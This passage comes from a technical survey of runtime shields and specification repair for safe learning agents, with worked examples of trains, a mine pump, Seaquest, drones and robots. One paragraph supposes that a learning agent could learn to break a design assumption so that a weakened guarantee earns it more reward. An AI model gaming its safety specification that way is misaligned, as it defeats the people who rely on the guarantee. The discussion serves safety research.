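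For the train at 50 m and 20 m/s, an enforcer with the safe set as its mode invariant would let the agent accelerate at first and apply the brakes just before the train left the safe set. All four methods keep the train in the safe set if their assumptions hold, but they respond differently to the proposed acceleration:

| Method | Response |
|---|---|
| Barrier function with γ = 1 | brakes at 2.5 m/s² |
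| Test from the two-command dL proof | brakes at 5 m/s² |
| Arithmetic condition on the next state, nearest safe action | brakes at 2.34 m/s² |
| Enforcement between samples | accelerates for 0.35 s, then brakes at 5 m/s² |

The last method waits longest before intervening, but it leaves no margin for braking delay. If the brakes respond a tenth of a second late, the train stops 2.9 m past the limit. With the barrier function, the same delay only reduces the spare distance from 10 m to 7.2 m.

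## Revising the specification when an assumption fails

The filters in the previous section keep the train in the safe set only while the brakes work as the model assumes. A GR(1) shield also depends on its assumptions, so when one fails, Georgescu and colleagues repair the specification and compute a new shield while the system is running. Their method requires true-or-false propositions. Other groups have built parts of such a method for STL or for continuous states, but none of the work described below combines them into a complete loop.

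### The repair loop for GR(1)

The main example is a pump that keeps a mine from flooding. The specification has two guarantees and two assumptions:

- After high water, the pump runs: G(highwater → X pump).
- After methane, the pump is off, because it could ignite the gas: G(methane → X ¬pump).
- The designers assume that two pumping steps in a row clear the high water.
- They also assume that high water and methane never occur together: G(¬highwater ∨ ¬methane).

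Suppose that high water and methane do occur together one day. The repair then takes five steps.

1. A checker compares every step of the run with the assumptions. It finds the violation, and the system pauses the agent.
2. A learning program weakens the assumptions. It uses inductive logic programming, which searches for logical rules that fit given examples. The example here is the recorded run, and the new assumptions must allow it. The simplest solution is to delete the assumption that high water and methane never coincide.
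3. A synthesis tool tests whether the guarantees are still realizable. They are not, because the pump would have to be on and off at once.
4. The tool returns a counter-strategy, which is a way for the environment to force a violation. The learning program looks for weaker guarantees that this counter-strategy can't violate, trying small changes before large ones. It may need several counter-strategies before the specification becomes realizable. In the mine, the first guarantee becomes G(highwater ∧ ¬methane → X pump).
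5. The tool computes the winning region of the new specification, and the shield uses it from then on.

Georgescu and colleagues prove that the recorded run satisfies the new assumptions, that the new specification is realizable, and that neither the assumptions nor the guarantees are stricter than before. They conclude that the current state lies in the new winning region, so the agent can continue safely.

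The four properties alone do not support that conclusion, because a specification can be realizable from the start of a run but not from the agent's current state. A run can also satisfy the new assumptions and have broken no guarantee yet, but end in a state from which a violation is certain. The old shield selected actions under the old assumptions, so it may not have avoided such states.

### Two experiments

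In both experiments, the agents trained while the original assumptions held and then faced an environment that broke one of them. For the mine, Georgescu and colleagues added an electricity price of either 1 or 4 per unit, so an agent can save money by pumping early when power is cheap. Each learning agent trained for 200,000 steps, and the results are averages over 10 random seeds. "Success" is the share of test episodes that satisfy the repaired guarantees, since no controller could satisfy the original ones.

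| Controller | Reward in the test | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed controller from the original specification | −821 | 0.00 |
| Fixed controller from the repaired specification | −1018 | 1.00 |
| Learning agent without a shield | −672 | 0.00 |
| Learning agent, shield for one guarantee only (two versions) | −669 and −814 | 0.00 |
| Learning agent, static shield for both guarantees | −747 | 0.00 |
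| Learning agent, adaptive shield | −765 | 1.00 |
| Constrained policy optimisation | −780 | 0.01 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | −691 | 0.01 |

The last two methods train the agent to respect a constraint and do not check its actions afterwards. Both succeeded in every training episode, so the training results did not indicate that they would fail in the test.

When water and methane coincided, the static shield for both guarantees had no action it could permit, so it allowed whatever the agent chose, and the agent pumped despite the methane. The agent spent only about 1 per cent of its time in these situations, but one wrong action fails an episode.

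Only the adaptive shield combined success with a good reward. However, its advantage over the repaired fixed controller (−765 against −1018) comes mostly from letting an agent choose when to pump. A fairer test of the repair would compare the adaptive shield with a learning agent that has the repaired shield from the start. The mine experiment doesn't include that comparison, but the other experiment does.

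The other experiment uses Seaquest, an Atari game in which a submarine rescues divers and must surface before its oxygen runs out. The shield assumes that each step under water uses one unit of oxygen. In the test, the rate doubles once the oxygen falls to 48 of 64 units. The experiment used 5 random seeds and trained agents for 10 million steps.

| Agent | Reward in training | Reward in the test | Success in the test |
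|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 142 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| Simple shield that looks only at the oxygen level | 377 | 0.2 | 0.01 |
| Static shield from the original specification | 224 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| Shield from the repaired specification, computed in advance | 262 | 75.6 | 1.00 |
| Adaptive shield | 225 | 58.8 | 1.00 |
| Constrained policy optimisation | 20 | 20.0 | 1.00 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 20 | 22.5 | 1.00 |

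Success here means only that the submarine never ran out of oxygen, regardless of what happened to the divers. The two constrained methods succeeded with very cautious policies that earned little reward in training or in the test. The adaptive shield earned about as much test reward as the shield computed in advance, given their standard errors of 20.4 and 13.9. It achieved the same safety, and nobody had to know about the faster rate beforehand.

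The designers did have to anticipate a faster rate, though. Their specification already contained a variable for it, a rule for its effect, and, for each oxygen level, an assumption that the faster rate does not start at that level. The repair deleted one of these assumptions. If the submarine had started to lose three units per step, the specification would have had no rule for that rate.

The repair also dropped the goals of rescuing the divers at the two deepest levels, 68 and 92. The submarine moves 4 units of depth per step, so a dive to depth d and back takes d/2 steps and uses d units of oxygen at the double rate. A full tank holds 64 units, so the submarine can still rescue the divers at 24 and 44 but not the deeper ones.

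The violation happened early enough for the repair to work. After 16 steps at the normal rate, the submarine has 48 units of oxygen left and is at a depth of at most 64. Surfacing from 64 at the double rate takes 32 units, so the repair always comes in time. If the rate had doubled with 40 units left, the submarine could already have been at 92. The old shield would have allowed this because surfacing from there takes 23 units at the normal rate. At the double rate it takes 46, so no repair could have saved the oxygen guarantee.

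### A margin that shrinks before the violation

An assumption about true-or-false propositions gives no warning before it fails. An STL assumption has a robustness value, so a monitor can report how close it is to failing. Suppose the train's designers assume that full braking always achieves at least 5 m/s². As rain sets in, braking falls from its dry-rail value of 5.6 m/s² to 5.3, 5.1 and then 4.8 over successive stops. The margins are 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and −0.2 m/s², so a program that starts repairing the specification when the margin reaches 0.3 does so two stops before the assumption fails.

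To get this notice, the designers have to assume weaker brakes than the train normally has, which reduces performance. The notice also helps only with gradual changes, since a burst brake line takes the margin from 0.6 to well below zero in one step. The monitor gets evidence about the brakes only when the train uses them, so an hour of steady driving provides no evidence about the rails. Fisman and Sudit (2025), in *Runtime Consultants*, argue more generally that an alarm after a violation may come too late, and propose a monitor that recommends the next action instead.

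STL also makes some assumptions checkable that GR(1) leaves open. In one version of the mine example, the pump must always clear high water eventually. This is realizable only if methane disappears for two steps in a row again and again, so Georgescu and colleagues add that as an assumption. No finite recording can refute it, and their checker can only issue a warning when no such pause has occurred for a long time. With a time limit, the assumption could read

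G F[0,600] G[0,2](methane ≤ 1%)

so that a two-second pause must begin within ten minutes of every moment. A monitor can detect a violation of this version after 602 seconds.

When a requirement changes, its monitor has to change too. *Runtime Verification of Self-Adaptive Systems with Changing Requirements* (Carwehl, Vogel and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a network of medical sensors. After each request for data, the thermometer has to reply within two seconds and the pulse sensor within two seconds after that. If someone adds a sensor in the middle of a cycle and restarts the monitor, the record of the thermometer's reply is lost and the monitor waits for a second one. Carwehl and colleagues instead update the running monitor and keep its progress. On a prototype of the network and a standard benchmark, this was more than five times faster than installing and restarting a new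 monitor. Their requirements are in metric temporal logic, which puts deadlines on events rather than on real-valued signals.

### Moving a threshold or a deadline

In STL, the obvious way to weaken a requirement is to change its numbers. Chu, Shedden and colleagues (2023), in *Runtime Resolution of Feature Interactions through Adaptive Requirement Weakening*, define an extension called weakSTL, in which designers write next to each number how far a program may move it. For shifts i and j between zero and these limits, the weaker versions are:

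| Formula | Weaker version |
|---|---|
| μ(x) ≥ 0 | μ(x) + i ≥ 0 |
| G[a,b] φ | G[a+i, b−j] φ |
| F[a,b] φ | F[a−i, b+j] φ |
| ¬φ | ¬φ′, where φ′ is stronger than φ |

Shortening the interval of "always" or lengthening the interval of "eventually" makes the formula easier to satisfy. Chu and colleagues do not allow changes to the interval of "until", arguing that a later end also forces the left-hand condition to hold for longer. This restriction is unnecessary under the definition given earlier, because a wider interval keeps all the moments at which the right-hand condition may come true and adds new ones.

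Chu and colleagues give the example of a drone that is carrying an organ to a hospital when turbulence drains its battery. One program is meant to continue to the hospital, while another must land the drone when the battery falls below 10 per cent. Giving one program priority would mean losing the organ or ignoring the battery rule. Chu and colleagues instead lower the threshold, but never below 5 per cent. A program could also reduce the required speed to save power, so that the threshold only has to fall to 8 per cent. They use a mixed-integer program to find the smallest change that removes the conflict. Their prototype runs with PX4, an open-source autopilot, in simulated flights.

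Weakening a requirement by the smallest sufficient amount leaves no margin. Chu and Garlan (2024), in *Integrating Graceful Degradation and Recovery through Requirement-driven Adaptation*, describe an underwater vehicle that must maintain a thrust of 100 N, but its engine delivers 110 N and then only 80 N, so the robustness is −20. If the requirement falls to 70 N, the robustness becomes 10, and they measure the degree of weakening as the difference, 30. The smallest sufficient degree would be 20, which gives a new requirement of 80 N, so another slight loss of thrust would require another repair. A designer can avoid this by asking for the smallest change that leaves a certain margin.

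For a deadline, the search is simple, because a later deadline is never harder to meet. A program can therefore try the latest acceptable deadline and, if that works, narrow down the earliest feasible one by repeated halving. The underwater vehicle has to be within 10 metres of a pipeline within 5 seconds whenever visibility falls below 20 metres:

visibility < 20 → F[0,5](distance < 10)

Chu and Garlan let the designer specify an optimal version of the requirement, here with a 5-second deadline, and a minimal version with a 15-second deadline. The program may choose any deadline in between. In murky water, a 15-second deadline lets the vehicle descend more slowly. When the water clears, a second optimisation strengthens the requirement as far as the new conditions permit, until the deadline is back at 5 seconds. The repair loop for GR(1) has no such step. Each repair weakens the assumptions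 and guarantees or leaves them unchanged, so a few unusual days could leave the mine with a permanently weakened specification.

Chu and Garlan report that their method satisfied the requirements to a higher degree than an existing framework for self-adapting robots in 100 randomly generated missions with murky water and failing thrusters. They measured this by the robustness of the minimal requirement, which is close to the quantity their own program optimises.

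The repair of the mine specification added a new condition, "and no methane", which can't be done by changing numbers alone. Raising the water level that counts as high would make the conflict rarer without resolving it. An STL counterpart to the GR(1) loop would also need to learn new conditions from a recorded run.

### Testing whether the new requirement is achievable

The GR(1) loop depends on an exact test of realizability. Realizability is undecidable in general over continuous states, so every available test can be wrong or inconclusive.

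Chu and Garlan define the right time to weaken a requirement as when some sequence of actions by the environment would make every system response fail. Checking for this condition frequently would take too much computation, so their program waits for events the designer has listed, such as a failed thruster. It then looks for a weaker requirement and a sequence of system actions that satisfies it in one predicted future. A game formulation would require a response to every future the assumptions allow.

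A planner based on mixed-integer programming can test a requirement in a similar way, by checking whether the program has a solution. *Diagnosis and Repair for Synthesis from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* builds on this. When there is no solution, the method identifies the conditions that conflict and suggests changes to them. For example, the train with braking limited to 3.9 m/s² was still moving at 0.5 m/s after five seconds, when the formula allowed at most 0.1 m/s. The engineer can add a variable s ≥ 0 to the speed condition,

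vₜ ≤ 0.1 + s + M(1 − qₜ)

and have the solver minimise s. The result is 0.4, so a speed limit of 0.5 m/s would be achievable. Alternatively, the engineer can keep the limit and extend the deadline to six seconds.

Such a test checks only a fixed number of steps ahead, so it can accept a requirement that the train is bound to break later. A test on a grid is too strict, because the game also rejects states from which the train can stop. A repair loop that relied on the grid test would sometimes weaken the stopping requirement unnecessarily.

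Rodríguez and colleagues, in their work on unrealizable shields, provide a test whose negative answers are reliable. It copies the specification for k steps and asks a solver for a sequence of environment moves that leads to a violation whatever the system does:

∃ x₀, …, xₖ₋₁ ∀ y₀, …, yₖ₋₁: the specification fails within k steps.

Here the x values belong to the environment and the y values to the system. The method treats every condition beyond step k as satisfied, so any violation it finds is real. It starts with k = 1 and increases k until it finds a violation or reaches a limit. This gives engineers a short, readable explanation, such as "the environment plays 1 and then 2", whereas a complete strategy for the environment can be hard to interpret.

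Some specifications are unrealizable even though no fixed sequence of environment moves defeats every system. Suppose the system names a number in each step, and the specification says that the environment must never repeat that number in the next step. The environment can violate this by repeating whatever number the system just named, but no sequence chosen in advance works against every system. Rodríguez and colleagues therefore also search for conditional explanations, in which the environment's later moves depend on what the system has done. This search finds every violation that the environment can force within k steps, but it does not rule out later ones.

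Both methods can be used in a repair loop. If a game on a grid has a winning controller, the requirement is achievable and can stay. If the bounded search finds an explanation, the requirement has to change. In the remaining cases, the program can't determine whether the requirement is achievable, so the designer has to decide beforehand whether it should then weaken the requirement or stop the machine. Rodríguez and colleagues use LTL with arithmetic conditions, so an engineer would first have to translate an STL formula into discrete steps.

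### A new shield within a control step

Even when the requirement is achievable, the new shield has to be ready in time. *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (Corsi, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem for safe sets that change during the run. The paper's robot drives through unknown terrain and sees obstacles only within a small square around it. Each new obstacle changes the set of safe positions.

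Corsi and colleagues cannot compute a shield in advance for every possible arrangement of obstacles, because even their coarsest grid divides the square into 400 cells, which allows 2⁴⁰⁰ arrangements. Instead, they compute one shield for each single obstacle cell, which gives 400 shields on that grid. During the run, they permit only the actions that the shields for all cells containing obstacles permit.

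This combination can contain dead ends, which are states where no action is permitted. In a narrow passage, for example, the shield for an obstacle on the left may permit only a right turn, while the shield for one on the right permits only a left turn. The program removes such states with the usual backward search for safety games. The search is faster than starting from scratch because the individual shields have already ruled out many actions.

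Preparation took about 3 minutes on the coarsest grid and 19 minutes on the finest. During the run, each update took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds on average. On the finest grid, updating was up to five times faster than computing a complete new shield. The updates are still slow for the robot, whose model has a control step of 0.1 seconds.

The robot also needs a safe way to change from one shield to the next. Corsi and colleagues treat everything outside the visible square as an obstacle, so each shield can keep the robot safe within the area it has already seen. If the robot's current state is outside the new shield's safe set, the robot keeps using the old shield until a later one covers its state. They prove that the robot then always has a safe action, as long as the obstacles do not move. The robot can still get stuck, as it sometimes did in their simulations.

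This handover works because the old shield stays correct when a new obstacle appears. It was computed without information about the terrain outside the square and does not depend on it. When the brakes get weaker, the old shield is wrong about the area it covers, so the system has no sound shield to use while a program computes a new one.

### Brakes that weaken at 55 metres

The previous section described a train that applies full braking at the 55 m mark while travelling at 20 m/s, after rain has cut its braking rate from 5 to 4 m/s². It will stop at 105 m instead of the 95 m the old model predicts.

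The monitor raises the alarm after one second, when the train is at 73 m and moving at 16 m/s. The repair is easy as far as the assumption is concerned, since it only has to replace 5 by 4. The new safe set is

x + v²/8 ≤ 100

and a train that starts far enough back can stay in it. The repaired specification is therefore realizable in general. But for this train the left side is 73 + 16²/8 = 105. A bounded search from the current state confirms the problem. After two more seconds of full braking the train is at 97 m and has broken no rule, but after three it is at 103 m. The search thus finds the violation with k = 3 and misses it with k = 2.

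No new shield can restore the original guarantee, so it must be weakened. The program could move the stopping point to 105 m or allow the train to pass 100 m at low speed, though the train will still be moving at 6.3 m/s there. Whether either change is acceptable depends on what lies beyond 100 m, which the formula does not describe. Moving the stopping point is harmless if the track is clear for another 20 m, but the revised specification permits a collision if another train is standing at 102 m.

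Faster software would have made little difference, because full braking is the best action throughout, whether or not the program has finished the repair. Knowing about the rails earlier would have helped. With brakes of 4 m/s², a train at 20 m/s can stop in time if it starts braking by the 50 m mark. This train passed that mark a quarter of a second before it reached 55 m. A short brake test further back would have revealed the problem while there was still room to stop. Alternatively, the designers could have assumed 4 m/s² from the start, but the train would then have to begin braking 10 m earlier from 20 m/s on every journey, even on dry rails.

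Designers can also work out the consequences of a failed assumption before the train runs. A train in the old safe set that applies full braking at speed v stops by 100 m if it decelerates at 5 m/s². If it decelerates at only 4 m/s², it overruns by at most v²/8 − v²/10 = v²/40. This is 10 m at 20 m/s, so a speed limit of 20 m/s and 10 m of clear track beyond the 100 m mark cover this failure. With that speed limit, the original shield also provides a weaker guarantee, x ≤ 110 m for brakes of at least 4 m/s².

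This works because full braking is right for the train under both assumptions. Georgescu and colleagues pause the agent's normal operation during a repair, and they note that the exchange between the learning program and the synthesis tool can become slow for large specifications. A computer game can be paused that long, but a drone in strong wind has to keep flying, so its designers have to choose in advance what it should do during the repair.

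### Which guarantees may change, and who decides

To resolve the conflict between pumping and methane in the mine, Georgescu and colleagues weaken the pumping guarantee because they consider an explosion the greater danger. This is a judgement about mines that doesn't follow from the logic. A program could instead have weakened the methane guarantee and let the pump run in methane whenever the water is high. That specification would also be realizable and would satisfy all four properties in the theorem.

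Designers still have to judge which requirement to relax, even when a program searches for the smallest change to the specification. To compare lowering the battery threshold for landing by 5 percentage points with delivering ten minutes later, the program needs a rate for converting between battery charge and time. If the designer doesn't choose that rate, the units in the formula set it arbitrarily.

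Carwehl and colleagues have a person decide which requirements have changed and how. They write that automating this fully would be difficult and "also possibly not desired". That is practical when a hospital adds a sensor to a patient's monitor. But the train has about two and a half seconds between the alarm and the 100 m mark, so for such systems people have to decide beforehand. They can record the decision as limits in weakSTL or as Chu and Garlan's minimal requirements. A limit of zero marks a requirement that the program may never weaken. If no solution exists within the limits, the program has to report this and switch to an emergency action rather than weaken a requirement beyond its limit.

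People can still review a repair afterwards. For the Seaquest repair, Georgescu and colleagues print a short log that lists the violated assumption, the assumption the program removed and the two rescue goals it gave up. An engineer can use this log to restore the goals if the oxygen supply returns to normal. Without such a review, small repairs can accumulate. The search tries mild changes first, but if they all fail, it can end with a guarantee that is always true and so forbids nothing.

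Learning agents are another reason for fixed limits. If an agent's own actions can break an assumption, and the weakened guarantee lets it earn more reward, training may teach it to break the assumption. In both experiments the assumptions held throughout training, so the agents had no opportunity to learn this. The results therefore do not show whether an agent that keeps learning after a repair would learn to break assumptions.

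## Updating the model and the signals from run-time data

Repairs are often needed because the designers assumed too much, for example that full braking always achieves 5 m/s². Feng and colleagues instead start with bounds cautious enough for all the conditions the designers expect. The safety requirement stays fixed, and a program tightens the bounds as measurements come in. This gives the agent more freedom during the run without weakening any guarantee.

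### A proof with unknown numbers

The dL proof for the train left A, B, T and e as symbols, but the controller knew their values. Feng and colleagues add symbols whose values the controller does not know. In one of their examples, the agent commands an acceleration u between −B and A, and the train actually accelerates at

a = θu + φ

where θ > 0 describes how strongly the train responds to commands and φ is a constant disturbance. The controller knows only that θ lies between θ_min and θ_max and that φ is at most φ_max. Full braking (u = −B) therefore slows the train by at least

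b = θ_min·B − φ_max

and the safe set becomes x + v²/(2b) ≤ e. With B = 5 m/s² and e = 100 m, a train at 20 m/s has these limits:

| What the controller knows | Guaranteed braking | Distance needed to stop | Must brake by |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ ≥ 0.8 and φ ≤ 0.5 | 3.5 m/s² | 57.1 m | 42.9 m |
| θ ≥ 0.95 and φ ≤ 0.1 | 4.65 m/s² | 43.0 m | 57.0 m |
| θ = 1 and φ = 0 | 5 m/s² | 40 m | 60 m |

The bounds are symbols in the proof, so it holds for every row of this table. When a bound changes, the shield substitutes the new value into its formula and needs no new proof or synthesis.

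Tightening the bounds must never shrink the safe set. Otherwise, a new measurement could move the agent from a state classified as safe to one classified as unsafe, with no way back. Feng and colleagues require the designer to prove this condition. The proof is easy for the train, because raising θ_min or lowering φ_max can only increase b. The designer must also prove that the shield always permits at least one action, which for the train is full braking.

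In the previous section, rain weakened the train's brakes and it could not stop in time. A shield that started from a guaranteed braking rate of 3.5 m/s² would have prevented this. But the method assumes that θ and φ are constant, and it never loosens a bound on them. If the shield learns on dry rails that the brakes achieve 4.65 m/s² and it then starts to rain, the train may again be unable to stop in time. A designer who expects such changes has to model the quantity as a function of time or position and limit how fast it can change.

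The published test for a command u mistakenly overstates the braking when u is negative. It predicts the next state with an acceleration of θ_max·u + φ_max, which is the highest possible value if u is positive but not if u is negative. With θ between 0.8 and 1.2 and φ at most 0.5, the test uses a deceleration of 3.1 m/s² for a command of −3 m/s², although only 1.9 m/s² is guaranteed. A sound test would use θ_min for negative commands. The mistake does not affect the paper's experiments, which use other models.

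### Turning measurements into bounds

Each measured acceleration contains random noise, which Feng and colleagues assume to be Gaussian with a known standard deviation σ. Two measurements under different commands are enough to estimate θ, because subtracting one from the other cancels φ. For example, if a command of 2 m/s² gives a measured 2.00 m/s² and a command of −4 m/s² gives −3.82 m/s², the response changes by 5.82 m/s² when the command changes by 6 m/s², so the estimate of θ is 5.82/6 = 0.97.

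If σ is 0.02 m/s², this estimate has a standard deviation of √2 · 0.02/6, or 0.0047. A Gaussian error has a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding 4.75 standard deviations in a given direction, so at that risk θ is at least 0.97 − 0.022 = 0.948. If the two commands had been only 0.5 m/s² apart, the margin would have been 0.27 instead of 0.022, so an agent learns little about its brakes from steady driving.

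The designer sets a total risk ε for the whole run, and each statistical estimate uses up part of it. The probability that at least one bound is wrong is at most the sum of the individual risks. Feng and colleagues prove that a run that starts in the safe set with correct bounds stays safe throughout with probability at least 1 − ε. Once the estimates have used up ε, the program stops updating the bounds, but the shield keeps using the last ones.

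A separate policy, which can be a neural network, chooses when to use the budget and which measurements to combine. It receives the number of measurements and the states in which the agent took them, but not their values, because it could otherwise pick the most favourable ones. Suppose it computed 100 bounds from separate measurements, each with a 1 per cent risk of being wrong, and kept only the tightest. That bound would be wrong if any of the 100 was, and the probability of this is 63 per cent. The program also never uses a measurement in more than one control cycle, because its value may already have influenced where the agent went next.

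### Bounds that hold only nearby

A track's slope can vary along its length, so a single constant φ does not describe it well. Feng and colleagues represent the effect of the slope by an unknown function f(x), which is positive where a downhill slope pushes the train forward. The designer supplies a global limit F on f and a constant k that limits how much f can change per metre.

Suppose F is 1.5 m/s², k is 0.005 m/s² per metre, and measurements show that f is at most 0.1 m/s² at the train's position. The shield calculates the stopping distance from 20 m/s in two steps:

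1. Using only the global limit, full braking achieves at least 5 − 1.5 = 3.5 m/s², so the train stops within 57.1 m.
2. Over 57.1 m, f can rise by at most 0.29 m/s², so it stays below 0.39 m/s² until the train stops. Full braking therefore achieves at least 4.61 m/s², and the train stops within 43.3 m.

The bound of 0.1 m/s² loosens as the train moves. At 20 m/s, it grows by 0.1 m/s² every second until a new measurement tightens it.

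The program can also combine measurements from several positions. If ωᵢ is the value measured at position xᵢ, and the weights λᵢ add up to 1, then the bound on f(x) is

Σ λᵢ(ωᵢ + k·|x − xᵢ|) + z·σ·√(Σ λᵢ²)

where z is the number of standard deviations that matches the chosen risk. The nearest measurement alone keeps the distance term small, while an average over many measurements keeps the noise term small.

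Whether sensor noise or distance matters more depends on the track and the sensor, and Feng and colleagues tested a case of each. With k = 0.002 and σ = 0.001, a single measurement at a risk of 10⁻⁸ needs a noise allowance of only 0.006 m/s², but using a measurement from 100 m back adds 0.2 m/s² for distance. With k = 0.00001 and σ = 1, a single measurement needs a noise allowance of 5.6 m/s², which is useless because F is only 2.5. Averaging 20 measurements reduces this to 1.25 m/s², and even a measurement from 600 m back adds only 0.006 m/s² for distance.

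In the first case, a fixed rule that combined the available measurements at every step had a higher average return (9.6) than one that combined them every 20 steps (8.5). In the second case, the every-step rule averaged 6.4 and the 20-step rule averaged 8.7. The learned policy averaged 9.1 in both cases, slightly below the better fixed rule in the first and slightly above it in the second.

### Four case studies

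In the experiments, Feng and colleagues compared three agents: one without a shield, one with a shield that kept its initial bounds, and one with an adaptive shield. The first two still received the estimated bounds as inputs, so all three had the same information.

| Task | Return, no shield | Return, fixed bounds | Return, adaptive | Crashes without a shield (training / testing) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
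| Train on one hilly track | 8.3 | 5.5 | 7.0 | 110.7 / 1.3 |
| Train on changing tracks, precise sensor | 10.0 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 102.7 / 0 |
| Train on changing tracks, noisy sensor | 9.5 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 94.3 / 0.7 |
| Robot looking for a bridge | 3.9 | −5.0 | 4.2 | 325.7 / 0.7 |
| Aircraft avoiding another aircraft | 6.7 | 4.5 | 6.6 | 987.0 / 25.0 |

The figures are averages over three random seeds. Neither shield allowed any crashes in training or testing. On the changing tracks, the return includes a small bonus for unspent budget, so it does not measure speed alone.

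The robot has to cross a river at night without knowing where the bridge is. Its lamp reveals the bridge only within 5 m, and using the lamp reduces its reward. With fixed bounds, the shield could not rule out that the robot would miss the bridge, so the robot never crossed. With the adaptive shield, it learned to walk to the river, switch on the lamp and follow the bank until it found the bridge.

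In the aircraft example, the other aircraft either follows the rules of a collision-avoidance system or may do anything. The agent gets two pieces of evidence about which is true, a radio call and the other aircraft's path. Each has a 10⁻⁴ probability of wrongly indicating that an aircraft follows the rules. The risk budget is 10⁻⁷ per episode, so one piece of evidence is not enough, but two independent pieces have a joint risk of 10⁻⁸. If a single fault could make both misleading, the joint risk could be as high as 10⁻⁴, a thousand times the budget.

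The noise in the first train example is uniform, up to 0.3 m/s², rather than Gaussian, so it requires a general inequality for averages. The adaptive agent scored 7.0 with Hoeffding's inequality, which uses the range of the noise. With Chebyshev's, which uses only the variance, it scored 5.4, no better than with fixed bounds. At a risk of 10⁻⁵, the allowance for an average of 20 measurements is about 0.32 m/s² with Hoeffding's inequality and 12 m/s² with Chebyshev's. Because this noise never exceeds 0.3 m/s², adding 0.3 to a single measurement would be slightly better than even Hoeffding's inequality at that risk, and would use none of the budget.

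### The price of the guarantee

An expert has to write the model, find the invariant and prove that both are sound. The case studies produced 32 proof obligations, of which 27 needed little or no help. Feng and colleagues estimate that an experienced KeYmaera X user can prove each of the other five in less than an hour. The shield adds little computation at run time and never took up more than 15 per cent of the training time.

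The noise model is a more serious concern. A bound with a risk of 10⁻⁷ allows for an error of 5.2 standard deviations. If the sensor is twice as noisy as the designer assumed, the same margin covers only 2.6 standard deviations, and the bound fails about one time in 200. A constant sensor bias would also break the guarantee, because averaging does not remove it. The experiments could not reveal these problems because the simulators followed the assumed models.

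Larger budgets led to crashes in some tasks. With a budget of 0.1 per episode, the train with the noisy sensor crashed 124 times on average during training, which is consistent with the theorem's limit of 400 crashes on average in 4,000 episodes. With a budget of 10⁻³ the average was 0.3 crashes, and with 10⁻⁵ or less there were none.

Even a small risk per episode adds up. At 10⁻⁷ per episode, the 4,000 episodes have a total risk of at most 1 in 2,500. But a fleet of 1,000 trains making 20 journeys a day completes 7.3 million journeys a year. If each journey has its own risk budget of 10⁻⁷, the theorem guarantees only that the probability of at least one accident in a year is below 73 per cent.

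Delgrange (2026) argues in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* that methods for verifying agents while they learn either require an accurate safety model or fully known dynamics, or do not scale to large domains. Feng and colleagues relax the need for an accurate model by allowing the numbers in the equations to be unknown, but the equations must still have the right form.

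### Learning the unknown function with a Gaussian process

Many other adaptive methods learn the unknown part of the dynamics with a Gaussian process, which treats it as a random function. The designer chooses a kernel, a formula for how strongly the function's values at two points are correlated, and the program uses measurements to calculate a mean and a standard deviation at any other point. A shield can then allow for values within several standard deviations of the mean.

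This approach does not require a hard limit such as k, but the kernel has a similar role. Suppose the slope effect typically varies by s = 1 m/s², and the train has an exact measurement at one position. With the most common kernel, the standard deviation at a distance r is

s·√(1 − e^(−r²/ℓ²))

where ℓ is the distance over which the track's slope stays similar. At 50 m from the measurement, this is 0.10 m/s² if ℓ is 500 m and 0.47 m/s² if ℓ is 100 m. The safety margin thus changes almost fivefold with a number that the designer chooses or estimates from the same data.

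Feng and colleagues criticise such guarantees as hard to interpret and dependent on assumptions that are "nearly impossible to validate experimentally". The criticism is fair for railways, where an engineer can look up how sharply a slope may change but not the correct kernel. For an effect such as turbulence around a drone, however, a hard limit may be just as difficult to justify. A Gaussian process is also easier to apply when nobody knows the form of the function being learned.

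### Signals that contain errors

Feng and colleagues' shield learns about the brakes and the track but treats the train's measured position and speed as exact. If the speedometer shows 20 m/s when the train is moving at 20.5 m/s, the train needs an extra 2.2 m to stop when braking at 4.65 m/s². The error can be much larger for a car that estimates clearance from a camera image, and it has no useful limit if the camera misses an obstacle.

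One solution is to tighten each predicate according to the uncertainty. Safaoui, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Risk-Bounded Temporal Logic Control of Continuous-Time Stochastic Systems*, do this for linear systems when the mean and covariance of the noise are known but the shape of its distribution is not. If a train's position has a standard deviation s, the requirement x ≤ 100 becomes a condition on the mean position:

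mean of x ≤ 100 − s·√((1 − η)/η)

where η is the permitted risk. For s = 0.5 m and η = 5 per cent, the margin is 2.2 m. For Gaussian noise 0.8 m would be enough, so not knowing the shape costs 1.4 m. The cost grows quickly for small risks. At one in a million, the margin is 500 m, against 2.4 m for Gaussian noise.

Safaoui and colleagues first fix the feedback part of the controller, which determines how the uncertainty develops over time. They can then plan the mean path using ordinary predicates with margins known in advance. But the risk η applies to each predicate at each moment, so an "always" requirement can hold in this logic even when the probability of at least one violation during the run is well above η.

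### Measuring how wrong the predictions are

Conformal prediction uses the errors a predictor made on earlier runs to bound its error on the next one, without requiring a known variance or distribution. *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (Lindemann, Qin and colleagues, 2022) applies it to a monitor that predicts whether a run will satisfy an STL formula.

Unlike Deshmukh and colleagues' monitor, which allows for every possible continuation of the signal, this one predicts a single future trajectory, usually with a neural network. Lindemann and colleagues then correct its robustness for past errors:

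1. They collect calibration runs that the network did not see in training.
2. For each run, they subtract the true robustness from the predicted one. A positive result means that the prediction was too optimistic.
3. They sort these errors from smallest to largest. For n runs and a permitted risk δ, they take the error C at position (n + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up.
4. During a new run, they subtract C from the predicted robustness. If the result is positive, the monitor clears the run.

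With 99 calibration runs and a risk of 5 per cent, C is the 95th smallest calibration error. If the new run comes from the same distribution as the 99 others, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among all the errors. It therefore exceeds C with a probability of at most 5 per cent.

Suppose C is 3 m for the car behind the lorry. If the network predicts a robustness of 4 m, the monitor clears the run with a margin of 1 m. If it predicts 2 m, the monitor can't clear the run, but this doesn't mean a violation is likely. The argument works for any source of error, so it can also cover a camera's errors if the calibration runs include the true distances, measured by a more accurate instrument.

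The 5 per cent is a share of all runs, as with the earlier limit on wrong STL translations. If the monitor clears only one run in ten, up to half of the cleared runs could therefore violate the requirement. Calibrating only on runs that end in a violation would instead limit the share of those runs that the monitor misses.

### Tests on an aircraft and a car

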